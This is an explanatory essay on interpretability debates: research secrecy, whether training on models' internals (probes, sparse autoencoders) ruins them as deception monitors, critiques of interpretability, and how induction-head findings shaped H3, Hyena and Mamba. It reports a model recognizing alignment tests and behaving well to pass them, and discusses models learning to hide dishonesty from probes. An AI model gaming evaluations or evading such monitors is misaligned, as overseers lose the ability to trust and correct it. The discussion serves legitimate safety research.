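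The company uses a calculation to explain why it doesn't trust everyone with everything. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the secrets, the chance that all of them do is $0.99^{30}$, or about 74%. At 95% each, it is 21%, and at 90%, 4%. This assumes that people leak independently. Under the same assumption, a network of 100 people who are each 99% reliable has only a 37% chance of keeping its secrets, which is discouraging for a network meant to cover much of the field.

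Suppose that, in the invented example, a member leaks the findings by taking a job at a company that builds stronger models. Capabilities then gain the full 3 months while safety still gains only 2, which turns a net gain of 1.8 months into a net loss of 1. Private sharing remains better than publishing without new researchers only if the chance of a leak is below about 29%. If thirty people are each 99% reliable, the chance is 26%, just under that limit. If they are each 95% reliable, it is far above it. The calculation is pessimistic, because many leaks are partial or come too late to matter much, but it supports keeping a few findings among a few people rather than closing a whole field.

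A commenter on Leahy's post raised the same practical problem. A closed network would have to screen its members and keep track of them, especially when capability-focused companies hired them, and it could never be certain it still served its purpose. Conjecture acknowledges that, between organizations, its system relies mostly on fear of a ruined reputation.

A single organization can keep its findings private more easily. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most new results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. It expected the policy to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get outside feedback. But its researchers also said that they thought more freely at closed retreats, where they didn't have to ask whether an idea was safe to share while they were still working it out. Defenders of openness tend to overlook this benefit. The evidence for it comes from people who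 already favored the policy, and MIRI was doing theoretical work that needed few outside tools.

Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge research. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a commenter asked how much each project that MIRI could describe had cost. For projects too dangerous to describe, the commenter asked for whatever MIRI could safely reveal, such as the hours spent on them. An employee replied that people might be overestimating how much MIRI had withheld for fear of speeding up AI, and that this fear wasn't why MIRI hadn't published a complete list of its outputs.

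Kross imagines a sealed laboratory that studies only interpretability. If it never releases its results, it can't make anyone's AI safer. If it gives them only to a few trusted AI companies, those companies will probably use them to build stronger models, whatever they intended. Soares's pledge is meant to prevent this. The hardest case is a company that does both interpretability and capability research, because its interpretability team would have to keep its best ideas from colleagues who work on capabilities.

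Companies are more used to keeping secrets from outsiders. Stan (2026) reported in October, in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish about their models, because they worried about trade secrets. This kind of secrecy keeps a finding from competitors but leaves the company free to use it in training its next model.

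## The dispute over training models on what their internals show

A developer who can detect signs of dishonesty in a model's activations can either only monitor them or also use them to train the model. Many safety researchers think training on these signs would ruin them for monitoring. The objection is several years old, but the dispute became much more heated in 2026, when the interpretability company Goodfire raised $150 million and set out a plan to use interpretability in training.

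### The last check that training has not touched

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." His reason was that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favors more aligned thoughts and partly favors unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

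In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, turned this into a rule, which Steven Byrnes quotes in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Mowshowitz calls training an AI with interpretability techniques "the Most Forbidden Technique" and says developers should train only on a model's final output. He argues that they need interpretability tools to detect misbehavior, and that if they train on those tools, the model will learn to hide its thinking where they most need to see it.

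The rule against training on activations assumes that they are the last evidence developers have. Developers already train on outputs, so good outputs are fairly weak evidence of what a model would do when nobody is checking. They can also check two earlier stages, the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and, before that, the activations. If they train on the activations too and the signs of bad behavior disappear, they can't tell whether the behavior itself has gone, and they have no earlier stage to check.

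Mowshowitz's rule goes further than Yudkowsky's statement. Yudkowsky says "partially" twice without giving proportions, and much of the later dispute is about those proportions. He wasn't defending interpretability as a solution either, since in the previous item on his list he points out that knowing one system is planning to kill us doesn't tell anyone how to build a stronger system that isn't. Goodfire has a similar reason for wanting to do more than detect problems.

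### Goodfire's plan to choose what a model learns

Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, set out the plan in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026). He objects to how developers now train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again, hoping that the tests catch everything that matters. He wants to see what each training example would teach a model and then choose which of those things it learns, an approach he calls intentional design.

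His example is a text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate. To see this coming, Goodfire uses the gradient, the list of small changes that would improve the model's score on the text. A sparse autoencoder supplies the features, and each feature $i$ gets a score:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_i(t)\,\left(f_i \cdot g_t\right)$$

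Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $a_i(t)$ is how active the feature is at token $t$, $f_i$ is the feature's direction, and $g_t$ is the gradient with respect to the model's activations at that token. A large score means training on the text would affect the feature a lot. For this text, the features include arithmetic and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So".

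McGrath says that deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails, because pirate talk still improves the model's score on the texts and the model finds another way to represent it. He concludes that an intervention should leave the model an acceptable way to score well, rather than work against gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly changes a model's parameters to improve its score. He says suitable algorithms exist, though so far they handle fairly simple behaviors. Eventually he would like a language model with a written constitution to monitor every update and decide what the trained model should learn from it.

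McGrath applies the same principle to probes. In *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he called running gradient descent through the probe itself an "extremely bad idea". The probe's gradient gives the exact direction to push each activation to lower the reading, whether or not the model becomes more honest.

Goodfire uses the probe's output as a reward instead, so training receives one number for each piece of text and no information about how to change the activations. In its work on reducing hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), it also ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The copy's activations depend only on the text it reads, so the model in training can improve its reward only by changing its text. McGrath thinks it was easier for the model to stop hallucinating than to find wording that kept the probe from detecting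 hallucinations. He doesn't claim that this holds for every behavior.

### Separate tools for training and testing

None of this resolves the worry about the last check, and McGrath accepts that training on a model's internals is in real tension with Amodei's plan to keep interpretability as a test. He suggests using different tools for training and testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly. Tests can be slow and use a lot of compute, since a developer needs to examine a model thoroughly only once before release. A developer might therefore train with sparse autoencoders and test with activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and AI agents that investigate a model at length.

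The tools may fail together, as Goodfire concedes in a footnote to its essay. The most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, and a model might come to represent something in a way that none of them can recover. McGrath puts more trust in very flexible tools such as activation oracles, but calls every solution to the problem hypothetical for now.

In the earlier example, 10 of 100 models were aligned. Suppose that a developer trains those models against one tool until they all pass it, without making any more of them aligned, and then applies a second tool as accurate as the test in that example. If the training has not affected the second tool's accuracy, half of the models that pass are aligned, as before. But if half of the 90 misaligned models have learned something that fools both tools, those 45 all pass, along with about 4.5 of the other 45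 and 9 aligned models, so only about 15% of the models that pass are aligned. The numbers are invented, but a second tool can lose most of its value long before it fails in all the same cases as the first.

*The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* (July 2026), by a researcher at the AI safety group Aether, sets the same limit. Developers may train on any measure of alignment, including one taken from internals, as long as they reserve other measures that are uncorrelated with it for testing. According to the post, measures can be correlated because training on one makes the others worse too, or because they share blind spots from the start. Nobody yet knows how to measure either kind of correlation very well.

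Another option is to keep an untouched model instead of an untouched tool. *Don't You Mean the Most Conditionally Forbidden Technique* proposes that developers run their evaluations on the model as it was before the interpretability training, and trust the new version no more than the old one. It also rules out any later training for capabilities, because that could bring the bad behavior back in a form that is harder to detect. This would severely restrict a company that wants to keep improving its model.

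### Rewards that leave beliefs alone

Byrnes thinks the objection is entirely right about straightforward versions of the technique in language models, but that human brains do something similar without the same result. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must be responding to a belief and, in effect, training the brain on what its internals show.

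Byrnes explains this by separating beliefs, which change when predictions turn out wrong, from desires, which change in response to reward. He suggests thinking of desires as a scoring formula applied to beliefs, much like a probe. An unpleasant reward can change what someone wants to do about a friend's suffering, but it doesn't directly change the belief that the friend is suffering. Byrnes's condition is therefore that the reward must not reshape the beliefs that the interpretability tool reads.

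He soon qualified this. An AI might already have two deceptive plans, one that sets off the alarm and one that doesn't. The reward won't create the second plan, but if the AI happens to try it, the reward will make the AI more likely to try it again. Training might also move toward the second plan in small steps, if partial versions of it earn some reward. So separating beliefs from desires removes the most direct pressure to hide things but leaves some indirect pressure. Byrnes still finds the approach much less obviously doomed than the usual one, though he says it may not be viable at all.

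Byrnes points out that language models have no such separation. A reward can change what the model represents as well as how it acts. One commenter suggested applying interpretability rewards only to the parameters responsible for desires, but was not sure that such parameters exist. Goodfire's frozen copy seems to meet about half of Byrnes's condition. The reward can't alter the activations that the probe reads during training, but it can alter the activations of the model that people will use, and an auditor would have to read those later.

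### The case for finding out

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026) defends research on these methods without endorsing their use in the most advanced models. Its author, who has worked on such methods, argues that some goals are easier to specify from a model's internals than from its behavior. For example, a developer may want to reward a model that acts for the right reasons, or penalize one that behaves well only because it detected that someone was watching.

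The author also finds the current convention arbitrary. All training optimizes some stand-in for what the developer wants, and the author sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals. Defenders of the rule reply, reasonably, that training on outputs leaves the internals available as a check. That is a reason for particular caution about training on internals, but it doesn't show how quickly such training would make them unreliable.

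The post mostly agrees with Goodfire about gradient descent. An intervention has to be extremely robust if the model can do well at a task only by defeating it. If the model has another good way to do the task, the intervention can be much less robust, because defeating it only has to be harder than switching to the alternative. The post also describes using internals to improve a model's coding style as less worrying than using them to make it honest.

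The author is more worried about probes that a developer keeps retraining, say every 100 steps. As in the toy model, training might move the traces of dishonesty into a direction that the original probe doesn't measure. If the probe was frozen, the developer could probably still find the traces by training a new probe afterwards. But a probe that is retrained during training would follow the traces into the new direction, and training would then move them again. If this goes on for long enough, the model may learn to represent dishonesty in a form that no simple probe can find. The author also expects retraining to make the technique work better, so developers would be tempted to do it. The Aether researcher, who also supports using internals in training, thinks occasional retraining might be useful.

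### Goodfire's customers and the launch of Silico

Some of the criticism is about money. Goodfire's February funding round valued it at $1.25 billion. In *TheManxLoiner's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, a critic said the company was built on measuring misalignment and then training against the measurement. The critic could not see how investors would get their money back unless Goodfire helped the leading AI companies train their models.

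McGrath replied that those companies would make terrible customers, because there are only a few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and they could easily copy whatever Goodfire showed them. He promised that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence, and said he would endorse the technique for a leading model only after finding a strong way to separate training from testing. But he declined to rule out the leading companies as customers. Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools, and he argued that a good alignment technique is useless if nobody uses it when it matters. The critic answered that one of those companies might buy Goodfire, and also raised the non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret, that Goodfire had asked employees to sign. McGrath said Goodfire's default paperwork no longer included them and that he understood why they made people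 trust him less.

They also disagreed about how central such training is to the business. McGrath said it is one of several directions and not crucial to profits. However, Goodfire's *Our Series B* (2026) lists intentional design first of the platform's two main uses, before scientific discovery. Dan Balsam, the company's chief technology officer, later said that shaping training is a small part of its research but will grow. So the critic seems right about how Goodfire promotes itself, even if most of its work is on other things.

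In July 2026 Goodfire opened a private beta of Silico, which the company's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises as "the first platform for intentional model design". For $1,000 a month, AI agents on the platform plan and run experiments on a customer's model. The announcement showed Silico reproducing Goodfire's method of using probes as rewards, and people on Twitter joked that somebody had at last built the Most Forbidden Technique. In response, the Aether researcher argued that the phrase had become a reflex.

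Balsam gave Goodfire's answer in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* (2026). He called the area "radically understudied" and said no broad class of techniques should be forbidden, because whether they work depends on the setup. He did not see how anyone could align AI without shaping its training: "I think we have to grab the steering wheel." Silico also lets more people help decide where the technique is used. Balsam said Goodfire has its own guardrails on the platform and would not, for example, let customers remove the safeguards from a very large model.

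### Where the two sides still disagree

The two sides agree in part. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that nobody should yet use these methods to train a leading model, and that the first principle is to "do no harm" to other people's plans for testing. Balsam would not currently use them to make a model less deceptive. The critic in the LessWrong thread wanted more research on separate tools, but not by Goodfire.

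They disagree about whether internals provide one check or many. Mowshowitz's rule treats them as a single check, which a developer loses by training on any part of it. The February post suggests there may be many, so activation oracles might still work on a model that has learned to evade probes. But it leaves open whether they would, and allows that all the tools may be fragile. In the example of the 100 models, the answer determines whether the figure is 50% or 15%, or even lower if every misaligned model fools both tools.

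They also disagree about how much a ban on training with interpretability would protect. The February post's author doesn't trust any existing lie detector and considers developers' use of interpretability in audits experimental. If interpretability never becomes a dependable test, the ban protects very little. Amodei and others who want to keep it as a test expect it to become dependable in a few years. Balsam adds that testing may not be enough by then. A developer can examine a model whose parameters stay fixed after release, but if future models keep learning during use, he thinks controlling what they learn will be the only option.

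The most practical disagreement is about what companies will do with the results. A commenter on the February post expects them to adopt any method that seems to work unless someone has already shown that it teaches models to hide things, which wrongly leaves critics to prove harm instead of companies to prove safety. The post's author thought companies were unlikely to do this soon, because changing a leading company's training system would be a lot of trouble. Another commenter estimated that adding a probe's output to the reward would take a few days.

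## The view that interpretability promises more safety than it delivers

If interpretability findings were of little use for safety, there would be less reason to risk publishing or training on them. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) argued that interpretability was a poor way to catch deceptive models, that it might do harm, and that many people entering the field could do more good elsewhere. He had taught interpretability in AI safety courses and regretted steering "too many people" toward it.

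### Doing the job without looking inside

Neel Nanda listed twenty ways interpretability might reduce the risks of AI. Segerie rejects most of them and writes that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it."

One item on Nanda's list was predicting what future models will be able to do. The example was the induction head, a mechanism that continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Models acquire it suddenly during training, along with a jump in ability. But researchers could detect the jump without looking inside the model, by regularly testing whether it could copy a random series of tokens. Interpretability explained the jump afterwards, and Segerie couldn't think of a case where the interpretability work had come first.

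Another item was auditing models for deception, which is why many people work on interpretability. Segerie thought this was out of reach in 2023. The best-known circuits did things like choosing between "Mary" and "John" to complete a sentence, and he couldn't see how finding more of them would help detect deception. He also borrows a deeper objection from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do if it finds itself in a jungle. Similarly, a model might behave well under supervision because that tends to be rewarded, and start thinking about seizing power only when it gets the chance. Even an excellent interpretability tool would find no such plan if it scanned the model before then.

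Segerie thinks some researchers misunderstood where danger comes from when they hoped to list every feature in a model and check for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous model or to one that is good at recognizing guns. Part of a model's thinking can also be outside the model, so if it looks up a recipe and follows it, the harm depends on the recipe.

Segerie would rather have people test models for dangerous abilities, stage demonstrations of deception, do the technical work that regulators need, and monitor models' chains of thought. Such monitoring depends on models doing their serious reasoning in readable text. Segerie thought there was about a 60% chance of this for systems near human level, while Fabien Roger, who had proposed the idea, put it at 20%. If Roger's estimate is right, developers will probably need another way to see what a model is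 thinking.

### Uses that nobody could have listed

Richard Ngo replied under Segerie's post that this is the wrong way to judge new science. He argued that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to give a practical reason for studying the planets. Ngo thinks interpretability is the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and that this is reason enough to do it. He agreed, however, that too many junior researchers were choosing it.

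This argument answers the demand for a list of uses well, but it would justify almost any basic research, and unforeseen uses can be harmful too. When Ngo made a similar argument in 2025, under Google DeepMind's post on its pragmatic turn, a commenter asked whether scientific curiosity had not also "got humanity into its current mess" with AI.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind gave a more practical defense, saying he expects interpretability to give other safety methods new abilities. For example, two AI systems debating a question might challenge each other's internal reasoning as well as their stated arguments. Segerie had objected that the results can advance capabilities and that models may learn to fool the tools. Shah pointed out that both objections apply to any attempt to build aligned models. They are reasons to slow AI down, which Segerie does want, but they don't show that interpretability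 is worse than other alignment research.

Segerie's comparison of interpretability with other work is the least supported part of his case. In a later exchange under *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a critic told him that he had listed the alternatives but was "mostly just asserting" their value. This is a serious gap, because an argument that people could use their time better needs some estimate of how much better those other uses are.

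*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* (2025) answers three general doubts that it draws from Segerie's post:

- Cryptography implies that a network could hide deception where no inspection would find it. The post accepts this but doubts that training produces such networks. Nobody can prove much about arbitrary programs either, yet programmers have formally verified versions of the Linux kernel.
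- A complete explanation of a model would cost too much. But engineers can check a bridge without tracking the crystals in its steel. If deception is also a large-scale behavior, and only a few such behaviors are active at each token, checking for it could be cheap.
- Progress is too slow. The post's author has the most sympathy with this doubt and thinks that very strange AI will probably arrive before even rough tools for tracking deception. The reply is only that modest extensions of current methods might turn out to be enough.

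The author considers none of these stories more than 50% likely and doesn't claim that interpretability matters more than coordination or ordinary testing. So the post shows that someone should work on interpretability, which Segerie agrees with, but it doesn't answer his question about how many people should.

The bridge analogy also suggests a different kind of interpretability. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and argues that researchers should study broad patterns of activity and largely give up on circuits. A leading model takes up terabytes, and the article argues that a one-paragraph explanation would probably leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. If a short explanation did exist, the model itself could probably be far smaller, so finding that explanation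 would also bring a large gain in capability.

Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Segerie, estimated that a successful explanation of a model would be at most a thousand times shorter than the model itself. For a model with a trillion parameters, that means at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages, which would take about two years to read at fifty pages an hour and forty hours a week. An AI could read it faster, but developers would then have to trust that AI. Greenblatt, like AI Frontiers, saw a clearer use for methods that start from a high-level question, such as whether a model is lying. Much of the criticism is therefore about reverse engineering and mostly doesn't apply to probes and steering.

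### How the criticisms have aged

Around the start of 2025, Segerie went back over his claims and graded them himself.

| Claim in 2023 | Segerie's later estimate that it was right |
|---|---|
| Interpretability does not predict future systems | Over 90% |
| Reverse engineering has no clear way forward | Over 90% |
| Interpretability gives a false sense of control | 70–90% |
| Other methods do the same jobs better | 30–70% |
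| Auditing for deception is out of reach | 30–70% |
| Useful findings will be too dangerous to publish | Under 10% |

He replaced the claim about deception with a weaker one, that auditing for it without interpretability is "currently much simpler". Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected. Simple probes had also detected sleeper agents, which are models that researchers train to misbehave when a trigger appears, though he wanted to know whether they would work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful. He still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods on a realistic task.

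Potts was in a similar position in August 2025. He calls the objection that interpretability has not helped with safety the "hardest-hitting" one, and admits that he has no success story to answer it with. He answers most other skeptics with confidence. To those who say neural networks are too complex to understand, he replies that biologists also study systems they did not build and can't fully observe, and are not discouraged.

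Segerie may have one now. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior had fallen to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers steered it away from recognizing tests, the rate rose to about 8%. The steering was only a partial correction, so the true rate may differ. Still, behavioral tests had failed on a leading model and examining its internals helped correct them, which Segerie had not expected. This result also weakens the objection about the robot in the jungle, because a model that behaves well only under supervision has to represent that it is being watched, even if it has no plan to find.

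Segerie also repeated Stephen Casper's complaint that no company was publicly known to use interpretability in a leading product. That is no longer true, since Google uses probes to monitor Gemini. The claim about prediction holds up better. Goodfire can estimate which features a given text would change in training, but that is much narrower than predicting what the next generation of models will be able to do. Reverse engineering models is still far off.

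The case for using models' internals to detect deception is stronger than it was in 2023, but it is not settled. Barez and colleagues expect that researchers will need to examine internals in the near term to diagnose failures that behavioral tests miss, though they think better training might reduce the need. They also report that activation oracles have not clearly helped AI agents that audit models.

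Progress may be slow partly because of what the field rewards. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) says that interpretability researchers still get too little credit for demonstrating practical value, whereas most machine learning researchers must show that a new method improves on established benchmarks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that if researchers must always compete with methods that need fewer resources and never look inside a model, only work that improves a score will survive, and understanding will suffer. Both could be right, since a field can neglect practical tests for years and then choose the wrong ones.

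### What the field costs when its findings are correct

Even if every finding were correct, interpretability could leave AI less safe by taking people and money from work that would have helped more. Barez and colleagues list this among the dangers of their own field. They note that training cross-layer transcoders, which trace how features in one layer affect later layers, can take thousands of hours of computing on graphics chips for a model with 9 billion parameters. The leading models are many times larger. Behavioral safeguards or further safety training might reduce risk sooner. They class the diversion of resources as a long-term danger and false confidence as a current one. They want funders to estimate how much safety the next investment would add compared with other uses of the money.

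They also count the delay to useful products as a drawback of waiting until developers completely understand their models. Segerie would count that delay as a benefit, since he wants humanity to wait "a couple of decades" before trying to align very powerful systems.

His evidence of overinvestment in interpretability comes from newcomers to AI safety. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, an AI safety training program, were about interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. But he also uses interpretability to get students interested in AI safety, and he suggested that such outreach was the best argument for interpretability. Some of the newcomers it attracts would otherwise have done no safety work, so counting all of them as lost to other safety research overstates the loss.

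The field is also small compared with the effort to build stronger models. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, guesses that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1% as many people as capabilities research and 0.01% as much funding. The website accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think interpretability is nowhere near ready for the big problems but would still like a foundation to spend a billion dollars on it. If the guess is roughly right, interpretability and other safety work are competing over a very small share of the people and money in AI research. That competition matters a lot to a safety funder with a fixed budget, but it is weak evidence about whether society as a whole spends too much on interpretability.

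Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks correctly, he would pay for a massive amount of adversarial testing now and invest seriously in interpretability for when those tests start to fail. It seems sensible to rely mostly on the methods Segerie prefers for now, without assuming they will keep working.

The companies that pay for interpretability have reasons besides safety. Amodei mentions decisions that must be explained by law, where a model nobody understands is hard to use. Selling interpretability for such purposes is fine, but it means that the field could grow quickly without improving safety much. Potts even advises researchers to diversify away from AI safety and seek more successes in improving models. That might reduce the pressure to exaggerate what interpretability does for safety, but it would also shift more of the field toward capabilities.

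### Reassurance for people who don't read the research

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. The firm used this claim to vouch for the integrity of openly released models. Nanda said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the claim was false. The If Anyone Builds It website recounts that the firm's partner Martin Casado, who had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, later admitted it was untrue. The programmer John Carmack had signed the statement without proofreading it. According to the website, nobody is known to have corrected the record with either government.

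Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May*, puts some of the blame on Anthropic. He thought that the company's publicity for its interpretability work encouraged such beliefs, and he had begun to suspect "safety washing", or research that makes a company look careful without making its models much safer. His immediate reason was a new paper on sparse autoencoders. He had made ten predictions about it, each with a probability, and by his count the paper achieved three of the ten things. His scoring rule gave it −0.74:

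$$3 - \sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i = -0.74$$

The probabilities add up to 3.74, so the paper fell short of his expectations by less than one result. His more important complaint was that Anthropic had not shown that its method could find and remove a harmful behavior better than existing techniques.

Commenters replied that Anthropic had been clear about how much work remained, and that the investors were to blame for the false statement. Casper called these points basically fair, but still thought that claims about interpretable features in large models had contributed to the misunderstanding. The 2024 paper came too late to have influenced the investors' 2023 statement, though Anthropic had promoted similar research in October 2023. The episode shows that people who would benefit from looser rules can use interpretability as an excuse. It is much weaker evidence that regulators believed them or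 changed any rule as a result.

Segerie worries that interpretability supports the idea that humanity must build dangerous AI and then find a way to control it, when humanity could decide not to build it. Ngo strongly disagrees. He thinks that making systems safe by design requires knowing what happens inside them, and he distrusts arguments that people should avoid useful work because it might encourage others to do something bad.

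## Has knowledge of internals made models more capable?

Much of the argument about capability spillover concerns what would happen if interpretability improved. But researchers have already used findings about models' internals to improve models by designing new architectures, making models cheaper to run, choosing training data and debugging. How much these cases matter depends on how much of each gain came from the finding and whether somebody would have made the same improvement without it.

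### How an induction head works

The most influential finding concerns induction heads, the parts of a model that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic argued in 2022 that these heads account for most of a language model's ability to learn from its prompt.

For each token, an attention head computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It scores the current token's query against the key of every earlier token, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. In effect, it copies information from the positions whose keys best match the query.

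Suppose a text mentions Dorothea Brooke and, several pages later, "Dorothea" appears again. An induction head helps the model predict "Brooke" in three steps:

1. In an early layer, a different head copies information from each token to the one after it. The activations at "Brooke" now show that the previous token was "Dorothea".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query at the second "Dorothea" that matches any position whose previous token was "Dorothea". The best match is "Brooke".
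3. The head copies "Brooke" from that position, which makes the model more likely to predict it next.

This works even for a name that never appeared in training, because the heads match tokens within the text. But it takes a lot of computation, since a head makes about 50 million comparisons for a text of 10,000 tokens and about 200 million for one twice as long.

### What H3 took from induction heads

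State-space models avoid this cost by carrying a fixed-size summary of the text, called the state, from one token to the next:

$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i + D u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the input at token $i$, $x_i$ is the state and $y_i$ is the output. Training sets the matrices $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$, which in early versions were the same for every token. The amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. By 2022 these models did well on audio but were clearly worse at language than Transformers, the standard attention-based design.

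In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used the research on induction heads to find out why state-space models did worse than attention models at language modeling. They tested small models on two artificial tasks. In one, a marker appears twice in a string of 30 tokens, and the model has to repeat whatever followed it the first time. In the other, called associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2". A two-layer attention model got everything right. A state-space design called GSS scored 6.8% on the marker task, where guessing would score 5%, and 78% on associative recall, where guessing would score 25%.

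Fu and colleagues concluded that state-space models lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular event, and comparing tokens from different parts of the text. They designed a new layer, H3, to supply both:

$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three transformed copies of the input, and $\odot$ means multiplying them number by number. Suppose the text contains the pair "a 3". The shift component holds the most recent tokens, so it still has the "a" when the "3" arrives. The inner multiplication then lets the "3" through to the diagonal component, which can hold it for the rest of the text. When "a" appears again, multiplying by $Q$ retrieves the "3". This works much like the induction head, but uses a fixed-size memory instead of searching every earlier token.

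H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the two tasks. To see whether this carried over to real text, Fu and colleagues trained models with about 125 million parameters and measured their perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones, so lower is better. The Transformer scored 20.6.

| Design | Perplexity without attention | Perplexity with two attention layers |
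|---|---|---|
| GSS | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

Without attention, H3 is 3 points better than GSS and nearly as good as the Transformer. This is good evidence that the research on induction heads identified a real weakness. But only the hybrids, which have two attention layers, beat the Transformer. The H3 hybrid beat it by 1.0 point, and the GSS hybrid, whose design did not draw on that research, beat it by 0.8. So H3's design accounted for only about a fifth of the improvement over the Transformer, probably because two attention layers can do most of the recall by themselves.

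Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest had a perplexity of 5.4 on a standard collection of texts, against 5.7 for GPT-Neo, an openly released Transformer of the same size. This comparison is less controlled because other people trained GPT-Neo. A smaller H3 hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer of similar size, but that speed comes from the fixed-size state, which older state-space models also had. Training at this scale also depended on FlashConv, a new way to run the calculations efficiently on graphics chips, which was unrelated to interpretability.

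Even the associative recall task came from earlier work. Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper for it, so others could have used it to diagnose state-space models before anyone had described an induction head. The interpretability research did help by giving them a strong reason to think the task mattered for language, but it contributed only modestly to the hybrid that performed best.

### Hyena and the value of a cheap test

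Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) relied on interpretability more openly in *Hyena Hierarchy*, describing their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". They made associative recall harder by using longer texts and larger vocabularies, and added tasks such as counting and arithmetic. Their design, Hyena, replaces attention with long convolutions, in which each output is a weighted sum of earlier inputs, alternating with multiplications that depend on the input.

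A small Hyena model scored 98% on recall with a vocabulary of 30 tokens, compared with 92% for a Transformer and 13% for H3. On real text, Hyena matched a Transformer with 355 million parameters with about a fifth less training computation. Compared with a highly optimized version of attention, it was slower on texts shorter than about 4,000 tokens, about twice as fast at 8,000, and 100 times as fast at 64,000.

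The main benefit of interpretability for Poli and colleagues was a way to screen designs with little compute. Among the five designs they compared, those that did better at recall with a vocabulary of 10 also did better on real text, and Hyena and the Transformer tied for first on both. If this holds generally, a researcher can discard a bad idea after training a tiny model. Five designs are too few to be sure, and this easy version of the recall test could not separate the best two.

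The savings come from avoiding attention's comparisons. Several groups were already trying to avoid them, and Poli and colleagues list many earlier attempts. Somebody would probably have found a competitive design anyway, but perhaps later and after more expensive failures.

### What became of H3 and Hyena

Neither design replaced the Transformer for language, but Hyena did better in biology. *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes StripedHyena 2, a successor to Hyena used in Evo 2, a genomics model with 40 billion parameters. StripedHyena 2 trains 1.2 to 2.9 times as fast as a Transformer. In a smaller test on DNA, it reached a perplexity of 2.83, against 3.09 for a model that used only attention. It still includes a few attention layers.

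Ku and colleagues also suggest that hybrids have struggled to become standard for language because they combine several kinds of layer built to do the same job. Most designers of alternatives to attention tried to match its ability to recall earlier text, then added attention layers anyway because their models needed them to compete. This explanation fits the small difference between the GSS and H3 hybrids. It also suggests that the finding about induction heads may have led some designers to work on a problem that a few attention layers already solved.

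H3 had more influence through Mamba, a state-space model based partly on its layout (Gu and Dao, 2023, *Mamba*). Gu and Dao again tested models on an induction-head task, along with one that requires copying some tokens and ignoring others. Earlier state-space models applied the same matrices to every token, so they couldn't store information selectively. Gu and Dao made some of these parameters depend on the current token. Their model with 3 billion parameters matched Transformers twice its size, and a small version solved the induction-head task on texts of more than a million tokens. Interpretability research contributed to Mamba through both H3's design and the tests.

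By 2026 some very large models used layers descended from Mamba. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models built mostly from layers based on Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, and mixture-of-experts layers, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The models have just a few attention layers. The largest version, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. The models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) keep the hybrid design.

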